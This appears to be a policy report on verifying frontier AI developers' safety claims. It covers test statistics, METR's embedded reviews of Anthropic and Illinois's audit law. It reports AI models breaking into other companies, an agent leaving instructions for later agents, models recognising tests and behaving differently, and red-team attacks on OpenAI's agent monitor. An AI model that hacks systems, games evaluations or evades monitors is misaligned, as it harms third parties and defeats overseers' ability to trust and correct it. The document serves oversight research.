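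The true response rate could therefore be much higher than 14 per cent, but nobody outside the companies can check. Casper and his co-authors compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, medicines, energy, transport and finance. They recommend that the AI industry adopt similar formal procedures for responding to a finding, correcting the fault and verifying the correction. A simple version would require companies to answer every serious finding in writing within a fixed time, and to give their reasons if they reject it.

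### What a clean test proves

A test that finds no dangerous behavior is harder to interpret. Suppose an evaluator gives Larkfield's model 1,000 separate tasks and the model does nothing dangerous. The model may never behave dangerously, or it may do so rarely enough that it happened not to in those 1,000 tasks.

Statisticians can put a limit on the second possibility. Let p be the chance of failure on any one task. The chance of no failures in n independent tasks is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

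(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 tasks without a failure, the bound is 3/1,000, so the evaluator can't rule out a failure rate of 0.3 per cent. If customers gave the model a million similar tasks, it could fail about 3,000 times. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million tasks without a failure. This kind of testing works well for common faults, but it is a poor way to rule out rare and catastrophic ones.

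The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent. She would learn little more from a thousand slightly reworded versions of one question than from the question itself. AISI's runs in July weren't fully independent either, because one agent left instructions and accounts on a public website that later agents found and used. The remaining five models had no recorded incidents, but they had only 44 runs between them. If each had about nine, a model that overstepped in more than a quarter of its runs would still have had a 5 per cent chance of showing no incidents.

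The tasks must also resemble real use, and the model must behave the same way in tests as it does in real use. Apollo Research (2026) uses the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell a test from real use and adapt its behaviour. A model that can recognise tests and deceive evaluators could look harmless to all of them and behave differently after release.

The bound can be adjusted for this. Suppose that Larkfield's model recognises a share r of the tests and always behaves well in those. In the other tests, and in real use, it fails at a rate q. The failure rate that the evaluator observes is then (1 − r) × q, so her upper bound on q becomes 3 / (n × (1 − r)). After 1,000 clean tests, the results are:

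| Share of tests the model recognises | Upper bound on failures in real use |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| 20.6% | 0.38% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 99% | 30% |
| All | No useful bound |

The second row uses a measured figure. In the November 2025 talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), who runs Apollo, reported evaluation awareness rates of 1 to 2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 per cent for some experimental models. Hobbhahn also described experiments in which researchers altered this awareness directly. Models did more covert harm when researchers removed it and less when they added it, which suggests that awareness changes behaviour.

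Evaluators can't simply run a few more tests to make up for the 20.6 per cent, because they don't know the true value of r for the model they are testing. Much of what they know about models hiding their abilities comes from reading the models' written reasoning, and the Transluce researchers found that newer models' reasoning no longer shows when they have recognised the person they are talking to. Recognition is also unlikely to be random. Obvious opportunities to do something terrible are common in safety tests but rare in ordinary work, so a model may recognise the tests that matter most.

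Researchers disagree about the remedy. Apollo wants evaluators to see inside the model, where signs that it recognises a test may show up even if its written reasoning contains none. IAPS wants policymakers to ensure developers keep that reasoning readable. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that testers should sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't think anyone is looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that samples of real use don't let anyone anticipate problems. Chen, Ghersengorin and Conitzer (2025) argue that AI testing should account for strategic reasoning by the models, and propose analysing a test as a game between the evaluator and the model to work out when a clean result is still informative. These methods could be combined, but none of them yet gives an evaluator a reliable estimate of r.

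### Accidents during development

Several of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened while companies were testing their own models. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) reports that one of the models involved in the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed in July, was already in public use and another was still in testing. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It found that a contractor had mistakenly put a test environment online some months before, and that Anthropic's models had then hacked three other companies. The models stole data from one company and planted malware at another, and nobody noticed at the time. Nolan reported that in August Meta became the third developer to disclose such a breach, by its model Muse Spark 1.1.

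Freedman and Hadfield say the public knows about these cases only because the companies chose to disclose them. Both support the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill for licensed outside verifiers, and this claim helps their case. The claim is slightly too strong in the Hugging Face case, because Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and could have gone public. But it fits the Anthropic break-ins well, since Anthropic found them only by searching its own logs.

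*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo, 2026) argues that an outside test just before release would have come too late for the Hugging Face incident and others like it, because they arose much earlier in development. Apollo also lists three general limits of testing the final version. First, some of the worst dangers may arise while a company is using a model internally, for example if the model tampers with the training of its successor. Second, many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Third, a model may recognise that it is being tested.

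Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, because it was preparing to work inside AI companies as an embedded evaluator, with access close to an employee's. But its claim about timing is sound, because no examination of a finished model would have revealed the contractor's mistake at Anthropic. AISI, which has no such commercial interest, also wrote in October that risks were now emerging earlier, during development. Late testing also creates a practical problem when a company has already promised customers a release date, as Saunders said OpenAI often did. A tester who finds a serious fault days before that date is asking the company to break its promise.

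The final version is still worth testing despite the incidents. Customers get that version, with the filters and settings the company has chosen, and a last-minute change can weaken a safeguard that worked a month before. If the main worry is that an amateur will use Larkfield's model to make a weapon, someone has to test the model the amateur can buy. A government institute can also ask several companies' models the same questions and compare the answers.

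Outside tests can also reveal a model's dangerous tendencies, even if they come too late to prevent the first accident. AISI's July exercise revealed one in Mythos 5, but put strangers at some risk. Testers could learn more, and sooner, if companies gave them earlier versions and the models that staff use internally. To check the procedures around a model, they would also need to see how the company works, as METR has begun to do at Anthropic.

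## METR's reviews of Anthropic from the inside

METR's work at Anthropic is the most in-depth published review of a frontier developer so far. METR began as the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and became independent in 2023. For about a year it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports using documents, written answers and interviews. Since October 2026, six of its staff have had workspace at the company and nearly the same access as an employee.

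### How METR questions a risk report

In a risk report, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR checks whether the argument is sound. The first review was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), on the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would sabotage people's work on its own initiative. Anthropic rated this risk very low but not negligible. It gave METR full and redacted versions of the draft, so METR could see exactly what the public would not see. METR also read other internal material, sent the company written questions and interviewed key employees.

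METR (2026) was much more critical in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, and cited its own earlier research showing that people answer such surveys badly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

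METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests had since suggested that the model couldn't do research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in one of them. The tests are decent evidence, but the lack of public reports is much weaker evidence, since a company that had automated its research might not announce it.

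METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so it published two reviews, one of the report as first received and one that anticipated the changes. It recommended the original review to readers. If METR had published only the second review, Anthropic could have fixed the passages METR disliked, and readers would have seen only a milder review of a better report.

### Who controls what METR publishes

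Three of METR's publications on Anthropic from the autumn of 2026 show how much the terms can vary.

On 1 September, METR (2026) summarised a quick assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire, let METR interview one employee and gave METR ten working days to run a few tests of its own. METR drafted the summary, but Anthropic could edit it before METR approved the final text.

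On 20 October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the danger from models that act against their developers' wishes. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, because METR had agreed to the review before Anthropic announced deeper access. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Anthropic's comments led to small changes in wording and method but didn't change the conclusions.

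For the work published on 5 November, METR used the approach to transparency it had set out in mid-October. Anthropic could still redact anything that wasn't public, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material.

METR had tried another compromise in the spring with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and see private evidence about how well the companies controlled them. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside a company might deliberately harm it or others. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR organised the evidence by what harm the agents could do, why they might try and whether they would have the opportunity.

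Each company received a private report and decided which of its confidential evidence could appear in the public one. This let a company withhold embarrassing facts, but it couldn't change METR's conclusions because it had no right to approve the public report as a whole. METR considered this a real improvement on earlier agreements but conceded that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

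METR has since proposed more focused assessments. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* suggests studying whether a developer's training hides signs of worse misbehaviour, whether its internal agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up AI development. The November work at Anthropic was about the last of these.

### Had the July models crossed the threshold?

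Anthropic's policy includes an early-warning threshold for automated AI research, the danger behind the *Pacing the Frontier* letter. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives the two conditions in the July 2026 version of the policy:

1. Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
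2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to more computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic's August risk report covered its models as of 15 July. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that the company's best tests of research tasks had saturated, meaning the models scored too well for the tests to measure further progress. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company disclosed that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into its products. Its research was significantly faster as a result, though Anthropic judged that it was not yet twice as fast.

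The private version of the report was more tentative. Its central estimate of the acceleration was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall acceleration did exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

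METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

METR and Anthropic had many of the same numbers and differed mainly over how to describe an estimate so close to the threshold of two. Anthropic told the public that the figure was below two. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative, because the margin of error was far larger than the difference between the estimate and two.

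METR's own estimate for October shows how large the margin can be. It put the pace of progress at about twice the earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If the uncertainty is even in proportional terms, the middle of that range is

√(1.3 × 3) ≈ 1.97

and the chance that the true figure is above 2 is a little under half. A company in this position that waits for its best guess to reach two has about an even chance of declaring the threshold late. Since the threshold is supposed to give early warning, and since it counts progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it observes, METR's reading seems the better one. In Anthropic's defence, its staff believed that the estimate was too high, and the extra speed also had to come from AI.

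Under Anthropic's policy, crossing the threshold can also make a deeper outside review compulsory. Anthropic judged that the July models fell short of the threshold, which left that review optional. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for one anyway, but *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, noted that the Trust had not. Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily.

### What METR saw, and what the public saw

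From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied Anthropic's forecasts, scores for unreleased models and data from training runs, and interviewed researchers who could explain them. According to Brinsa, the access exceeded METR's expectations, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

On Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, which builds on a public one, progress had been about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace, but Mowshowitz pointed out that including the internal models makes that argument hard to sustain. Mowshowitz also noted that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, so they were probably not just finding what they were looking for.

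Doubling the pace of progress requires a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, explained why. Models improve because developers use more computing power and find better methods. If each normally contributes half of the growth, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows for anything from two to three times.

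Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which both matter equally:

progress in methods ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power stays the same, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about twelve times as productive. The two figures are close, but this is weak support because Cotra's estimate depends heavily on its assumptions, and METR had objected in May to relying on what Anthropic's staff said in a survey. Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

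The public can't retrace most of METR's reasoning. METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a reasonable safety concern, because publishing methods for faster research would intensify the race between developers, but a company would also want to withhold this information for commercial reasons.

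According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might stop progress from accelerating further, so readers have to take METR's word that it found none. METR did publish a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

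Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but thought the report was worth having despite them. He also backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could give the full evidence to people with the power to act on it.

Anthropic let METR publish its disagreement. According to Cotra, Anthropic told prospective investors that same week, in its stock market filing, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Companies can be sued for misleading investors, so Anthropic had good reason to be frank. But it still described meeting the threshold as a future event, whereas METR thought it might have happened by July.

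### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators continuous "employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models, which can't be learned from a test just before release. Amodei called this access the key step towards making any promise to slow down verifiable, and committed Anthropic to providing it whether or not other companies did. SE Gyges, a newsletter writer, quoted the commitment at the top of a hostile reply, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026).

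The new access began in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company wants evaluators to see safety information it can't publish, and to share evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that METR's team received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools.

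Anthropic looks for evaluators who are experts in testing frontier models and know how the tests can go wrong, for example because a model may only pretend to share its trainers' aims. It also looks for independence, so an evaluator shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic itself decides whether an evaluator meets them.

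Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions. In the November assessment, METR had sole control of its methods and findings. Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive details, which can include most of the best evidence, as they did in November.

METR's reviews fall between AAL-2 and AAL-3 audits by the January blueprint's standards. METR has had months of access to internal records and staff, and Anthropic doesn't pay for the reviews. But in an AAL-3 audit, the auditor would have full access to every model, and an oversight body would read the unredacted report.

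Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture. It was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models had hacked in July. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that access must come with expert evaluators and repeatable tests, EconoTimes reported. METR has the expertise, but a second team could repeat METR's November assessment only if Anthropic gave that team the same private data.

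Deeper access also makes the evaluator a more attractive target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its accounts for public AI models in March and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried, but failed, to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either case, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. Working on Anthropic's equipment should reduce how much secret material METR has to protect on its own.

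OpenAI has tried a narrower kind of inside access. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR announced in October that the two had found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had spent three weeks doing the same kind of work at Anthropic in March and had also found new weaknesses.

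METR is also one of the four organisations in OpenAI's November plan for embedded assessments. Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have taken part in pilot risk assessments with METR.

### The dispute over METR's independence

Gyges answered the question in the title with a flat "No." The essay appeared a month before the October arrangement began, but its main objections still apply. Gyges argued that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. In Gyges's view, calling such an arrangement a meaningful check was suspicious enough to look like an attempt to evade oversight.

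Some of the evidence for close ties comes from METR, which has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges praised the disclosure but thought it understated the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a company would generally be unfit to audit it, and Gyges argued that METR would probably have to withdraw by that standard.

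METR's disclosures help readers judge its work, but they don't make its staff any less likely to go easy on their friends. Its published record offers some reassurance, because METR publicly called Anthropic's February argument inadequate and later said the company might have crossed a threshold that Anthropic said it hadn't reached. But both times METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the overall level of risk. The simpler explanation is that the risk was low, though a sceptic could say that friends find it easier to criticise each other's reasoning than to call each other dangerous. Outsiders would need the redacted evidence to be sure.

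The staffing problem Gyges raises is easier to fix. METR announced in August that it had secured about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it can afford to hire. But it won't quickly find people who understand frontier models and have no ties to the companies that build them. Six evaluators can investigate a few questions thoroughly, as METR did with the pace of research, but they can't monitor a whole company.

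Anthropic invited METR in and can ask it to leave, an objection to which METR has no good answer. METR charges no fee, but it does need access. It also accepts free use of companies' models for its research and engineering, which is worth a lot, as its AI bill for the Hugging Face investigation showed. In the formula from the Gujarat example, F would be the value of that access to METR. METR's best protection is publicity, because Anthropic would embarrass itself by expelling evaluators soon after promising to let them in. That protection would be weakest in a crisis, when the findings might hurt the company more than the embarrassment would.

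METR also faced political criticism. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives described existing safety groups as too closely tied to the top companies. Critics also singled out people at METR for links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and counts AI among the gravest dangers. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR.

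METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. The timing rebuts the charge that an investigator's husband was on the board of the organisation under investigation, but the concern would remain for future work on OpenAI. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and that people from frontier companies are well suited to judge their models. This is true, but it is also why Brundage and colleagues proposed cooling-off periods.

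In a post on X, Bass (2026) made the broader accusation that METR depends financially on Anthropic's success. Bass claimed that the Good Ventures Foundation holds more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock and is by far the largest funder of a network of organisations that includes METR, and concluded that METR "is on Anthropic's payroll". Bass's figures are unverified, and the conclusion doesn't follow even if they are right. METR says it accepts no payment from the companies for this work, and the post doesn't show that a donor influenced any review. But a donor with a large stake in a company can still create a conflict of interest, even if the reviewer takes no money from the company itself.

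Bass also accused the network of exaggerating AI's dangers to win power for its members. Gyges worried that METR would be too lenient with Anthropic, while Bass thought METR had reasons to be both lenient with the company and alarmist about AI. Critics could cite the November finding of rapid acceleration as evidence for either suspicion. More published evidence would help settle the argument, but Anthropic decides how much METR can publish.

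### The comparison with bank supervisors

Amodei cited bank supervision as a precedent, since regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. Like those supervisors, METR's team works on site for long periods and sees records that the public doesn't. But bank supervisors have legal rights to information and can order a bank to change its practices, and the bank can't remove them if it dislikes their findings. Anthropic can turn down a request from METR, and METR can only publish its objections.

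Bank supervisors also have clearer standards. They can compare a bank's capital, which absorbs its losses, with a legal minimum. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) warned that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies was getting ahead of the science. Companies seldom make standardised safety claims that an outsider can prove or disprove, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. METR had to judge Anthropic against a threshold Anthropic had written, using measurements Anthropic supplied.

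METR compares favourably with bank supervisors on disclosure. They usually keep their findings about individual banks confidential, whereas METR said publicly that it disagreed with Anthropic and that important evidence was missing. Legal powers help only if supervisors use them. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had identified weaknesses before it collapsed in 2023, but the Federal Reserve later concluded that they had not acted forcefully enough.

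A law could give evaluators like METR a right of access that the company can't withdraw. Without one, the public depends on the companies' "goodwill", as Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi about their voluntary efforts at openness.

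## Illinois's compulsory yearly audit

Illinois is the first US state to make frontier developers hire an independent auditor. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and the audits begin in 2028. The auditor will have a legal right to see company records, a right METR doesn't have at Anthropic. But the developer will choose and pay the auditor, who will mainly check whether the developer followed its own safety framework.

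### Which companies need an auditor

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits only of "large frontier developers". These are companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning, and that had revenue above $500 million, together with their affiliates, in the previous calendar year. Running 10^26 operations would take about four months on 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second.

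The revenue test spares small companies the expense of an audit, but it also exempts a well-funded start-up that trains a very dangerous model before it has much revenue.

A company must hire its first auditor on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Illinois's requirement to have a safety framework starts on the same day. The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until well into 2028 or later.

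### What the auditor checks

The audit covers only section 10 of the act, which requires a company to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights, outside assessments and internal deployment. The company must also publish a report with each new model and send the state a summary of the risks from internal deployment, normally every three months. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

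Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model escaping control, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

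The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor doesn't have to check them. Law firms describe the audit's scope differently. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) refers to compliance with the act's requirements in general, while DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) limits the audit to the section on frameworks. The statute's wording supports DLA Piper's reading.

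An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists, much as Homewood and colleagues suggested. Latham & Watkins still expects a shortage of candidates at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or not be independent enough.

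Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. But a developer that dislikes one year's audit can hire a different auditor the next year, which was the main weakness of Gujarat's old system. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor could also sell advice to the developer. For conflicts such as friendships with the developer's staff, the act requires only disclosure.

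The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the act. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can forbid notes and copies. The act doesn't mention interviews, but the auditor must assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of the framework have real authority, and could hardly do that without talking to people.

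### The report and the fines

The auditor's report must state whether the company has "substantially complied" with section 10, explain any material deviations, and recommend ways to improve compliance. It also describes the audit's methods and the information the auditor reviewed, and lists the people who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest they have. The lead auditor signs the report.

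Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why, as far as it can without revealing what the redactions protect.

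DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The act exempts unredacted copies held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently thought that officials might obtain one, perhaps during a lawsuit. The act also provides an indirect check on redactions. Section 10 requires redactions to be necessary, and each auditor can read the previous year's report in full, so she can say whether the company removed too much. Her own report then goes through the same process.

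Only the attorney general can sue for the act's main fines, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. Companies can incur these fines for skipping the audit, making false statements, failing to report an incident or breaking their own frameworks. After a hearing, the emergency management agency can separately fine a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a yearly statement of its identity, owners and contacts, or for leaving false information in it. The January blueprint estimated that a moderately thorough audit would cost $1 million or more, so a company could save money by skipping its first audit and paying the fine. The act doesn't give anyone the power to stop a release because of a bad report.

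The act also protects employees who work on the most serious risks. A developer can't use a contract to stop them from reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to state or federal authorities, and can't punish them for doing so. Large developers must set up an anonymous internal channel for complaints, update the person who complained every month, and share complaints with directors every quarter. These rules cover much of what the former employees asked for in their letter of June 2024. The section's list of protected recipients for these reports doesn't include the auditor. But according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the law also amended the state's general Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation for good-faith disclosures of violations, which may help an employee who talks to the auditor.

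### Passing with weak rules

Suppose the act covers Larkfield in 2028 and the company's lawyers rewrite its framework. Larkfield had promised two weeks of testing by outside virologists, a promise it once broke, and now promises to consult outside experts "where appropriate". The new framework also raises the danger threshold from 50 to 90 per cent on the same textbook questions and calls for a yearly review of internal models. Larkfield publishes the changes within 30 days, as the act requires, with the justification that the old rules were too rigid.

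The auditor checks section 10 point by point. The framework describes a threshold, and staff tested the new model against it and logged a score of 62 per cent. A virologist joined one video call, which is enough under the new wording. The annual review was on time, and the minutes record the right executive's approval of the release. The auditor truthfully reports that Larkfield has substantially complied. The attorney general therefore has no broken promise to sue over, even though the model can help an amateur troubleshoot a failed experiment with a pathogen.

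The act requires the auditor to make recommendations about how to comply with section 10. It does not prevent the auditor from adding that a threshold of 90 per cent is reckless, but an auditor who wants next year's contract has little reason to volunteer more than the act requires.

A bolder auditor could come close to assessing adequacy by using the ban on false statements. If Larkfield has told the public that its model can't help an amateur make a weapon, she could ask whether that is true. Larkfield would reply that it relied on its test score, and the act excuses statements that a company made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. She would have to show that nobody could reasonably rely on such a test.

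The framework must also describe the company's approach to using national and international standards and industry best practices. This clause could become more useful as standards improve, because a company with an unusually lenient threshold would have to explain its approach, though it wouldn't have to adopt anyone else's threshold.

The fines may even encourage weak frameworks, because a cautious lawyer would recommend vague promises. A company that promises two weeks of expert testing risks a penalty if it stops after four days, but it would risk almost nothing if it had promised only to consult experts where appropriate.

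### Promises that someone checks

California and New York passed similar laws before Illinois, but neither requires an audit. Both rely on companies to publish their frameworks and report serious incidents.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
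| Whistleblower clauses | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three laws shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York set its threshold for a catastrophe at 100 casualties instead of 50, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), but Latham & Watkins treats the three laws' definitions as the same.

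According to a summary from the Governor of California (2025), companies and members of the public in California can report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, and the Department of Technology recommends updates to the law every year. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds that a company's framework must also cover the risks of internal deployment, and that the company may redact it.

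Incident reports leave out a great deal. Illinois's definition of an incident requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, with one exception. A model's deception of its developer also counts if the model does it to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. OpenAI's models stole benchmark answers from Hugging Face, and it isn't obvious that a similar break-in would meet this definition. Incident reports also can't show that a company skipped a safety test if no incident followed.

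California's approach grew out of a failed bill. According to Lawfare, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required third-party audits and made developers liable for catastrophic harm. He then convened a group of experts, whose work led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" policy.

Singer and colleagues explain the reasoning behind that policy in their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence legislators need to write better rules. It leaves the design of safety practices to the companies because they have much of the expertise.

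This is a sensible way to deal with uncertainty only if the verification is real. Singer and colleagues concede that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the report, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on it, has joined OpenAI.

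The California experts had already warned that "transparency alone is insufficient", citing the tobacco industry's success in misleading the public about the evidence. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) quoted that warning and argued that, without strong third-party verification, California might enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. That seems likely. Large developers in California already have to comply with their own frameworks, but a state lawyer would struggle to discover from outside that Larkfield's virologists had stopped after four days, which an auditor could learn from the invoices.

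The best argument for the Illinois audit is that it makes written promises enforceable. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a move from documenting safety procedures to demonstrating that they work as intended. Outside experts can already criticise a published framework, but the auditor can see whether the company follows it. If Larkfield weakens its rules to make the audit easier, it has to publish the new rules and its reason for changing them, and critics can criticise the new rules.

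In the formula from the Gujarat example, audits raise p, the chance that someone will expose a broken promise, but not the fine. If Larkfield can earn an extra $5 million by cutting its tests short and launching ten days early, a $1 million fine won't deter it, even if it is sure to be caught. Bad publicity might cost it more than the fine, because customers, insurers and investors would read that it had broken its own safety rules. The published report is therefore at least as important as the fine, and the company has a strong motive to redact it heavily.

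The audits will also have effects outside Illinois. Developers mostly use one framework for the whole country, and anyone can read a published audit. Officials in California and New York will therefore be able to see what an Illinois auditor found about a framework that their own laws also require.

### How the law passed

Illinois state senator Mary Edly-Allen, the bill's sponsor, and her allies announced the proposal on 13 May 2026. Both houses had passed it by 29 May, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. LegiScan records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. All five opponents were Republicans, according to the Daily Herald, but several other Republicans co-sponsored the bill.

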